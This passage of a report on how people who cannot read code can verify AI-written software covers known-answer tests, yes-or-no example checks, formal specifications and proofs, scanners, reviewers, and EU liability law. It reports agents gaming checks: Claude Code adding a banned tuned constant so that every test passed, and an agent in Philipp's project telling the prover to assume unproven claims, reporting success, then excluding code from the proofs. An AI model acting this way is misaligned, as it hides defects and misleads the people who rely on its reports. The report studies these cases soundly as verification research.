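A program can also match the known answers for a bad reason. *Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) gives a detailed example. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code over 12 working days while it wrote CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. Claude Code tested its functions against the correct results, which came from an established program called CLASS-PT.

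Nguyen recorded 15 problems, and the agent solved ten of them by comparing its figures with the reference results and tracing the differences. Nguyen helped with two more by noticing that some figures were the wrong size. The other three needed a physicist's judgment.

The most time-consuming of these took up 33 of the project's 57 sessions. The agent had chosen a design that treated a damping effect as the same in every direction, but for these results the effect depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight, so no choice of numbers could make the design work. The agent kept adjusting numbers anyway, and each change improved one result and made another worse. When Nguyen asked it in general terms to reconsider the design, it defended its choice. Once Nguyen named the missing physics, the agent rebuilt the calculation in a single session, and errors of 8 to 86 percent fell to around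 1 or 2 percent.

Two of the nine results were still slightly too far from the reference. The agent added a multiplier to one formula, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine within 1 percent. It saved the change, and every test passed. Nguyen's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary adjustable part of the formula.

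Nguyen asked whether the number stood for anything in the theory or came from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it did neither. The number only made the program fit the one set of conditions in the tests, and predictions for a different set would have been wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen credits the discovery to another check. Setting the number to zero made other errors rise above 1 percent, which showed that the number was hiding a defect. The agent replaced it within an hour with three lines of code that needed no tuned number.

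The bookkeeper could face the same problem if an agent made March balance by adding 1.3 percent to every invoice. She would reject this at once if she found out about it, because no such charge exists. Whenever the agent introduces a new parameter, Nguyen suggests asking what it corresponds to in the theory. A non-expert could similarly ask the agent to list every fixed number in the program and its source. The list might be incomplete, but the bookkeeper can judge a tax rate or a late fee on it better than most programmers could.

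This is one project with one supervisor, from April 2026, and models have improved since then. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record contains no cases where the physicist was wrong and the agent right. The marketing professionals Virk and Liu tested also knew their subject, but they missed serious flaws. Nguyen knew the method too and could say what the formula should look like before seeing the result, whereas many domain experts know only what a sensible result looks like.

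They can do more if the program shows its intermediate steps. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, found that agents were very good at particle physics calculations that divide into steps, each with its own check. Once an agent had completed one such calculation, similar ones took a few hours and little effort from the user. Likewise, the bookkeeper could ask for a subtotal per supplier and compare each one with the supplier's statement before looking at the yearly total.

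### Answering yes or no

Often the owner has no old results but can still judge a single case. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* describes TiCoder, a tool that relies on this. TiCoder has an AI write several candidate programs for the same request, along with a set of possible tests. It runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides them most evenly. It then asks the user whether the example result in that test is right and discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

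If the clinic had eight candidate booking apps, and four of them refunded a patient who cancels a Monday morning appointment on Friday afternoon, the receptionist's answer about that case would eliminate four. Two more questions that divided the rest evenly would leave one. But the method only works if the candidates behave differently. If all eight treat "two days" as 48 hours, they all handle the Friday case the same way, so there is no reason for the tool to ask about it.

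In the user study from 2024, 15 programmers tried to pick the correct program from a set of candidates, or to recognise that none was correct. They succeeded 40 percent of the time without questions and 84 percent of the time when they answered yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed result was right. When they had to supply the right result themselves, they succeeded 64 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than having no questions. One test asked for the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. The researchers add that people might not have caught the mistake if the tool had proposed 3.

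A newer tool asks the user about rules instead of individual results. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers add features to a website for managing conference papers. Each did one task with Claude Code alone and another with Aporia, which used the same model but kept asking questions such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. Aporia recorded the answers in an editable list and wrote tests for each answer.

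Afterwards, the programmers described from memory the rules that their software enforced. With Claude Code alone, 12.1 percent of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 4.7 percent with Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, when they could open the papers. Programmers also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine of the 14 said it had raised points they hadn't thought of. This is useful for access control, where problems usually arise because nobody thought to ask about a rule.

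Everyone in these two studies could program. A receptionist who can't might answer questions about her clinic just as well, but do worse on questions about what the software should do when a connection drops.

*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed for people who don't read code. The user clicks on parts of the running application to build a rule, such as "when I press Apply, the total changes". The tool then follows every path through the code that starts from that button and reports a fault if any path leaves the total unchanged. The same rule and code always give the same result because the tool doesn't rely on an AI's judgment.

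Vir and colleagues wrote rules for four small web applications and had an agent introduce 30 faults that broke those rules. FlowCheck found all 30, while the best of three AI models found 26. This shows that the tool can enforce a rule once it exists, but not that users would think of the right rules. The researchers wrote the rules themselves before the agent planted the faults, and they report no trial with users. The rules could fully cover 11 of 23 unplanted faults that AI tools had produced. They can require that a total depends on the discount code but can't check the arithmetic, and they can't detect two patients booking at the same moment.

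### What a proof proves

A formal proof covers every permitted input, whereas examples cover only the cases that somebody tried. Such a proof involves a specification, an argument that the program meets it, and a checker that confirms the argument.

A first attempt at specifying a function that sorts numbers from smallest to largest might require that no number in the output be larger than the one after it. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the output 1, 2, 3 meets this condition and 1, 3, 2 doesn't. But an empty list also meets it, because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Somebody could therefore write a function that always returns an empty list and prove it correct by this specification.

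The specification needs a second condition, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the counts didn't have to match, a function could turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3 and still pass.

Now suppose the function takes the numbers one at a time and puts each one into a new list, just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The new list starts empty, so it is in order. Each insertion keeps it in order, because everything before the inserted number is no larger and everything after it is larger. Each insertion also adds exactly one number and removes none. After the last insertion, both conditions hold, however long the input was.

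A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof that a program meets its specification only if every step follows from fixed rules. An AI can therefore write both the program and the proof, and the owner doesn't have to trust the AI or understand the proof. She still has to know that the specification describes what she wants, which the checker can't verify.

Experts can also misjudge a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an AI-written specification, labelled "strong" by expert reviewers, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. It should also have required every shared element to be in the result, because without that requirement an empty list always satisfies it.

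An automatic check found the gap by altering correct results and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. For the sorting function, somebody could change the correct result [1, 2, 3] to an empty list, to [1, 2] and to [1, 3, 2]. The first specification rejects only [1, 3, 2], so it is too weak. A non-expert could supply the correct examples and would see at once that an empty list is wrong. But Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, because only the user knows what they intended.

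### How far AI can get with proofs

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write whole projects with proofs. The researchers turned 43 real software projects into tasks in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. Each agent had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met all of that project's specifications. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, fully succeeded on 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on eight, and the other two configurations on two each.

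The best agent proved 87 percent of the individual specifications, but the code could still contain the faults that the missing proofs would have ruled out. Most of its unfinished projects were not close to completion. Stronger models have come out since, so the success rate is probably higher now.

In this test, people wrote or translated the specifications with AI help and reviewed them by hand. Some errors still got through and were discovered when agents proved that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code broke it. In five cases, the agent replaced a complicated method with a simpler one that met every specification but ran less efficiently. The specifications allowed this because they didn't mention speed, but the result might be too slow for an owner with a lot of data.

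*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project in which Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write encryption and secure communication software. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 claims about the collection. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer on a similar job. But for most of the software, the proofs covered only certain kinds of error while the program runs, such as reading outside a block of memory, and not whether the program computed the right thing.

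The proofs missed two faults. In one encryption scheme, the agent always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The code also passed the official known-answer tests for the smallest version, and only the tests for the larger versions revealed the mistake. In SSH, a standard way for computers to connect securely, the agent swapped two inputs to the calculation that produces the encryption keys. All the proofs went through, because nobody had put that calculation into the specification. When the software was connected to OpenSSH, an independent program, the connection appeared to start, but the first encrypted message failed.

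The agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some claims, by telling the prover to assume them and then reporting success. Philipp noticed and banned this, but the agent then excluded some code from the proofs altogether. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so an automatic ban on it would not have worked. Somebody told that all the proofs passed therefore also needs to know what the agent assumed and what it left out.

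Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Viverra*, describe a tool that writes a program along with short statements about it in ordinary language. A checker confirms each statement for a reduced version of the program in which loops repeat only a limited number of times, which is less than a full proof. In a study with 400 completed tasks, people answered questions about the code better when they had these statements. The tool is for developers, but a list of confirmed statements could also help an owner, as long as she remembers that the AI chose which statements to include.

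The receptionist's specification might begin with "no patient can open another patient's appointment". She can judge that sentence, but not its translation into formal language, which has to define whether "open" includes search results, exports and reminder emails. A proof about the app also wouldn't cover the hosting company's database settings unless somebody had included them. Mathematicians have the same problem on a smaller scale. When an AI produces a computer-checked proof, the checker guarantees that the proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

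### Platforms that leave less to get wrong

A platform can also take some decisions away from the builder and the agent. It can provide the login, store the data, and attach an owner to every record. The database then checks each request against that owner, so a patient who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address can't see another patient's record.

A platform can make a missing access rule easy to notice by refusing every request that no rule permits. In Moltbook's database, a missing rule let everybody read everything, and the site looked normal. On a platform that refuses by default, the same mistake would give the patient an empty page, which the receptionist would see on her first trial. The agent might then fix the empty page by giving everyone access, so the platform should also require the owner's confirmation before the agent makes a table public.

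Replit's separation of test data from live data is a similar safeguard. A platform can also afford careful checking more easily than a clinic can, because thousands of customers share the cost. However, a fault in the platform can affect all of those customers.

No platform can determine who should see what. The clinic has to decide whether a parent may open a teenager's appointments, or whether one doctor may read another's notes. The platform also doesn't ensure that the software handles refunds or clock changes correctly. It protects data only while the data stays on the platform, so it can't protect appointments that an owner exports to a spreadsheet and emails around.

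### Scanners

Automatic security scanners look for known kinds of flaw. *RealVuln* (2026) compares three types: tools that search the code using fixed rules, general AI models given a security prompt, and AI systems built for finding security flaws. Fixed rules work best on mistakes that are visible in the code, such as a password written into it. A missing access check is harder to find, because the scanner has to detect that an appointment belongs to a patient and that the code never checks whether the visitor is that patient.

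*VibeGuard* (2026) describes a scanner for AI-written code and lists the scanner's limits. The scanner can miss passwords in unusual formats and raise false alarms about test data. It doesn't run the program, so it can't find flaws that appear only when the program runs. Its developers tested it on planted faults and expect it to do worse on real projects.

AI-based auditing can do much better. The method Deng and colleagues used on 200 live applications also found 95.7 percent of the documented flaws in Juice Shop, a test application. But two of the researchers still had to weed out many false or doubtful findings from the live applications, and someone without programming skill wouldn't know which findings to believe.

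She could ask the agent to demonstrate each one on a copy of the app, for example with the two made-up patients. If it succeeds, she knows the flaw is real, but the flaw may still exist if it fails. An empty list is even weaker evidence, because the scanner may not look for the flaws this app has.

### Paying somebody to look

The remaining option is to hire an expert reader. Malo and colleagues count verification among the costs of building software, along with writing the code, migrating data, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. AI has made writing the code very cheap, so the reviewer's fee can easily be the largest cost.

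Suppose a reviewer charges £80 an hour and reads 300 lines an hour. Reviewing an application of 8,000 lines would take 27 hours and cost about £2,100, far more than having an agent build it. The agent may change the code the following week, and the review would then cover only the old version. A company with 1,000 customers could pay for the same review at about £2 per customer, which is one good reason to buy software instead of building it.

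The clinic can save money by having the reviewer check only the parts where a hidden fault would do the most harm. One day spent on logins, permissions, payments and backups would cost £640 at the same rate. The receptionist can check the layout and opening hours.

Choosing a reviewer is difficult for the same reason that judging the app is difficult. A report of "no serious problems" looks the same whether the reviewer spent a day on the code or ran a free scanner for ten minutes. A reviewer who also sells repairs has a reason to exaggerate the faults, so it may be better to hire one person to find them and another to fix them. Good programmers also miss things, as the experiment with hidden faults showed.

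One possible test of a reviewer is to have an agent plant three serious faults in a copy of the app and give the reviewer that copy. If each catch is independent, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of such faults would miss all three less than 1 percent of the time, while one who catches 10 percent would miss all three 73 percent of the time. The receptionist can count how many of the planted faults appear in the reviewer's report without understanding them, but she has to rely on the agent to plant real ones.

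Even an excellent reviewer doesn't know the clinic. The 48-hour refund rule would look like perfectly good code to somebody who doesn't work there.

### Which substitute covers what

The table compares these options on the four things an owner needs to verify.

| Substitute | Does what the owner asked | Handles unusual input | Resists misuse | Survives later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Yes, where old results exist | Only cases in the old records | No | Owner can rerun them after each change |
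| Domain knowledge | Yes, for results and rules the owner sees | Cases the owner thinks of | Hardly | Owner has to look again |
| Confirmed examples | Yes, where the tool asks | Cases the tool asks about | Only if a question covers it | Tool can keep the answers as tests |
| Formal proof | Only what the specification states | All permitted input, for what it states | Only what the specification states | Changed code needs a new proof |
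| Platform safeguards | No | Hardly | Common access faults | Protection stays in place |
| Scanners | No | Some crashes and errors | Known kinds of flaw | Owner can rerun them |
| Hired reviewer | Only with help from the owner | Often | Often | Can judge the structure, but only of one version |

A domain expert can cover much of the first two columns without help, because she already knows enough to check a program against old results and confirmed examples. She is least able to check for misuse, where platforms, scanners and reviewers provide most of the protection. The bookkeeper with a private program on her own computer may therefore need only her old accounts to check it, while the receptionist, who wants to put medical records online, also needs a safe platform or a reviewer.

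Only a reviewer can judge whether the code will be easy to change, but ease of change matters less when the owner has known answers and confirmed examples. If the code becomes too tangled, the owner can have an agent write a new program and test it on the same examples. If the Romanian teacher and her co-author had saved their tests in a form a computer can run, with the right result for each, much of the checking after a rebuild would take minutes.

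## When is it reasonable to rely on software its builder cannot check, and who answers for it?

Every substitute for having an expert read the code takes time or money, and for a small enough program, none may be worth it. Someone deciding whether to rely on an unchecked program can compare it with the alternative, often a subscription to similar software.

### The price of building and the price of buying

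Malo and colleagues compare the costs of buying and building software over a fixed period. The cost of buying includes the subscription, connecting the product to other systems, administering it, and being tied to one supplier. The cost of building includes everything from writing and verifying the program to hosting and maintaining it, plus the expected cost of failure, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. Building is the better choice if its total is lower after adjusting for things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust. They give no figures, so the ones below are invented.

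Suppose a self-employed dietitian wants software to plan her week. A subscription costs £30 a month, or £720 over 24 months. An agent can make her a private planner for £50, and running it costs £10 a month. It has a one-in-ten chance of breaking and costing her £100 in lost work. She then wants the same tool to hold her clients' records, which would carry a 5 percent chance of a leak costing £50,000. A £1,000 review would cut that chance to 0.5 percent.

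| Choice over 24 months | Making and running | Review | Expected failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | | | | £720 |
| Private planner | £290 | £0 | £10 | £300 |
| Tool with clients' records, no review | £290 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,790 |
| Tool with clients' records, reviewed | £290 | £1,000 | £250 | £1,540 |

She should build the planner, even if she never checks more than the screen. For the records, the review is worth £1,000 because it removes £2,250 of expected loss, but buying is still cheaper. If ten dietitians shared the tool and split the reviewer's fee, each would pay £640 in total, and building would be slightly cheaper. The comparison is slightly biased towards buying, because the formula includes no failure cost for the bought product, and vendors leak data too. If the vendor had a 0.5 percent chance of causing the same loss, the subscription's expected cost would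 be £970.

The dietitian cannot know that the chance of a leak is 5 percent, but she can work backwards. Making and running the tool costs £430 less than the subscription, and £430 is 0.86 percent of £50,000, so she only needs good reason to think the chance of a leak is below about 1 in 116. When nobody mentioned security, about a third of the working programs in BaxBench had a flaw that the attacks exposed. A flaw causes a leak only if somebody finds it, but she would still need much better evidence than a tool that seems to work.

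All this assumes she pays for the leak. If her clients bear the whole loss, she counts only the £290 and builds the unreviewed tool. She saves £430, and her clients face an expected loss of £2,500 that they never agreed to.

### Four things that matter

Whether it is reasonable to rely on such software depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do and partly on whether anyone would notice it. A mistake in the eye clinic's injection calculator could endanger somebody's sight, but a doctor can catch it with a calendar. Mistakes in Blashki's guideline checker may be as harmful, and they aren't visible to the user.

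Noticing a failure early also keeps the loss small. If a program undercharges customers by a total of £5 a day, an owner who compares the totals every week loses £35 before noticing, while one who looks only at the end of the year loses about £1,800.

A leaked medical record can't be taken back, but some failures can be undone, and an owner can often make sure of that in advance. She can keep the old spreadsheet going for two months, have the program prepare payments but send them herself, and store backups where the program can't delete them.

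It also matters who bears the risk. Blashki accepted it when he made his to-do list, but the receptionist's patients know even less about her booking app than she does, and may have no other way to get an appointment.

| Program | Serious failure | Would anyone notice? | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | A task disappears | Soon | Yes | The owner |
| Injection calculator | A late injection | Yes, with a calendar | Not always | Patients |
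| Monthly accounts | A wrong tax payment | Yes, against the invoices | Usually | Mostly the owner |
| Guideline checker | A bad treatment plan passes | Probably not | Not always | Patients |
| Booking app | Strangers read records | Possibly never | No | Patients |

People can reasonably rely on the first three without anyone reading the code, as long as somebody compares the output with the calendar or the invoices. The last two need more checking than that. Often the easiest precaution is to leave out the dangerous part. The dietitian, for example, might build her own planner but keep the records in a product she pays for.

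### How much review to ask for

People who welcome personal software, such as Blashki and Karpathy, have a strong case when it comes to programs like the to-do list. Requiring expert review of every program would put an end to most of these. A £1,000 review would raise the cost of the dietitian's planner from £300 to £1,300, and she would go back to the subscription.

In *When the Vibes Are Off*, Kemper (2025), a lawyer and researcher at Germany's National Institute for Public Administration, takes the stricter view that all code needs review and testing before release, and that language models "cannot deliver that. Yet." One of Kemper's arguments is that a company can have an agent write the risk assessment and technical documentation as well as the program. The documents will have the expected contents, but the security measures they describe may not exist. Kemper calls this "vibe compliance".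 The healthcare practice's backup monitors had a similar fault.

AI audits have now found more than a thousand exploitable flaws in live applications, so Kemper's claim that prompting can't find the vulnerabilities in code is out of date. People still had to sort the real flaws from the false alarms, which supports Kemper's demand for human review, though for a different reason than the one Kemper gave.

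A better rule would require review when a hidden failure could seriously hurt people who had no say in the matter, whether or not the software is released. A doctor who never shares a guideline checker could still harm patients with it, while a holiday quiz sent to friends puts nobody at risk.

Others expect better models to make review unnecessary. In the scenario Malo and colleagues describe, agents could turn ordinary requests into suitable specifications, check their own work and keep programs running, so anyone able to use a computer could commission a private tool. They say the evidence can't show when such help will be dependable, but they estimate that, if the trend in one set of benchmark tasks continues, at some point between September 2028 and August 2030 agents will complete a skilled person's month of work with 80 percent success.

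In the dietitian's case, better agents would have to cut the chance of a leak to about a sixth, from 5 percent to below 0.86 percent. That seems achievable, given how quickly the share of fully working programs has risen. But progress on features may not carry over to security, since a stronger model didn't reintroduce fewer security flaws in the experiment by Deng and colleagues.

The dietitian would also need to know that the chance had fallen. Suppose independent testers regularly attacked a random sample of each platform's new applications and published how many leaked data. She could then rely on a platform's record without understanding her own program, much as programmers rely on compilers whose output they never read. She would still have to check for herself that the program applied her rules as she intended, because the platform's record would not cover that.

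### The builder's responsibility and the platform's

After Red Access reported thousands of openly accessible corporate applications, Lovable said that it provides the tools to build securely, but that "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility", according to Futurism. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official US record, describes insufficient row-level security in sites built with Lovable. The company disputes the record on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data.

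Dor Zvi, the head of Red Access, thinks customers can't take on this responsibility. He told Axios that his mother builds things with Lovable and he doubts she will think about "role-based access", meaning different permissions for different kinds of user. Futurism adds that these companies attract customers by claiming that describing an application is enough to create one. It is hard to justify holding customers responsible for a technical setting after telling them they need no technical knowledge.

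The platforms have a better case for holding owners responsible when the setting is simple. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, says that users choose whether an application is public and can change this with one click. Anyone can decide whether people outside their company should be able to open an application, so an owner who chooses to allow it should be responsible for that choice. This defence works only if the platform asks owners to choose, because an owner whose application was public by default has not chosen anything.

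Row-level security is different because most of Lovable's customers will never have heard of it. The platform can add a safe default once. If 10,000 customers each spent an hour learning about database rules instead, many would still get them wrong. A sensible division of responsibility would have the owner decide who may see the data and the platform make the database enforce that decision.

### Apple's response

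An app store can stop a program before it reaches the public. Apple told AppleInsider that its staff still look at every app submitted to the App Store, with help from AI tools, and finish 90 percent of reviews within 48 hours. Over twelve weeks, they handled more than 200,000 submissions a week. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 1,250 people working full time, so it isn't safe to assume that a reviewer has checked whether one user can open another's records. Developers also send Apple the finished app without its source code, and the database usually runs somewhere else.

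Apple has also acted against the tools that build apps. On 26 March 2026 it removed Anything, an iPhone app that lets people make other apps by describing them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Apple had been blocking Anything's updates since December, and had also blocked updates to Replit and Vibecode. It cited a rule against apps downloading or running code that adds or changes features. Anything let users preview a newly built app on the phone, which meant running code that Apple had never seen. Its co-founder, Dhruv Amin, submitted a version that showed the preview in a web browser instead, but Apple rejected it and removed the app. Anything returned on 3 April, and 9to5Mac reports that Apple pulled it again a few days later.

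Apple says it has no rule specifically against vibe coding. The rule it applied has a good purpose, which is to stop developers from getting a harmless app approved and then making it malicious. But the developer Michael Tsai asks, in *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, why Apple blocked only the updates if the apps had been breaking a long-standing rule.

The rule also does little about unchecked software. Previewing an app on one's own phone is among the safest things a beginner can do with it. Finished apps go through Apple's ordinary review, and Amin says people have published thousands of them with Anything. The receptionist's patients open her booking app in a browser, so Apple never reviews it.

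### Product liability in the EU

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new rules on who pays when software causes harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. An injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the link between them. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. The rules cover products that reach the market after that date, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

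The directive applies only to commercial activity, so it does not cover a hobbyist who makes a travel app for the family. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside such activity. Giving an app away does not always exempt its maker, because a business that offers a free app to attract customers is still acting commercially.

Someone who sells an app is its manufacturer, even if an agent wrote every line. Sellers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, so being unable to read code is no defence. Nor do they owe less because a hacker exploited the flaw. Kemper had doubted that liability would deter careless builders, partly because software companies so often limit their warranties. For the harms the directive covers, however, sellers can't avoid liability through a warning or a contract clause.

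A business that builds a tool for its own use can also count as a manufacturer. If a clinic in Dublin made its own booking app, and a wrong appointment time delayed urgent treatment, the injured patient might have a claim against the clinic as the app's maker. The directive also makes it easier to sue over complicated products. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the patient may only have to show that one is likely. A clinic that never tested its app would have little evidence to rebut the claim.

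However, the directive covers only injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Someone could claim if an app deleted their family photographs, but SaaStr could not claim for its deleted business records. Leaks and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so broken access control, the most common kind of flaw in vibe-coded applications, is covered only if it leads to one of the listed harms. People whose records leak would have to rely on other law, mainly the EU's data protection rules, which the directive doesn't change.

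Platforms have a smaller share of the liability. An online marketplace is liable for a defective product only if an average consumer would think the marketplace or someone under its control supplied it, and only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. An app-building platform could be liable as the maker of a defective component, for example if it supplied a faulty login. It is less clear who is liable for code the platform's agent wrote at a customer's request, and courts will have to decide.

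### Security duties in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties that apply before anything goes wrong, most of them from 11 December 2027. Sellers will have to assess the risks, control access, release nothing with known exploitable flaws, and deal with new flaws for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The law firm Bristows concludes in *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe-coding?* that the act doesn't ban vibe-coding, but that software nobody has properly designed or reviewed is unlikely to meet its requirements.

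One duty already applies. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product has had to send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A seller who can't read code would need help at short notice.

Hobbyists are again mostly exempt. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, explains that the act doesn't cover a private person who offers free open-source software, even with a donation link. The person loses this exemption by charging for the software or demanding personal data for purposes such as advertising.

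The guidance, which is not legally binding, also leaves a large gap. The act applies to software that people install or otherwise receive to run themselves, but usually not to software that runs on the supplier's computers and is used through a browser. If the dietitian sold a phone app, the act would cover the app and the database it needs, but it usually wouldn't cover the same service sold as a website. A separate directive covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies, which may include the big app-building platforms but not a one-person business. Nearly all the AI-written projects that Deng and colleagues collected were web applications, so the act may miss much of the software in which researchers have found these flaws.

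Liability also changes a builder's decision only if she expects to pay. With a 5 percent chance of a leak, buying becomes cheaper for the dietitian once a leak would cost her more than £8,600. If she trades through a company that owns only £5,000, her expected loss is 5 percent of that, or £250. The unreviewed tool then costs £540 in total, compared with £720 for the subscription, so she would still build it even if the law made her company liable for the full £50,000. The product liability directive allows EU countries to compensate victims when the liable business is insolvent, but doesn't require them to.
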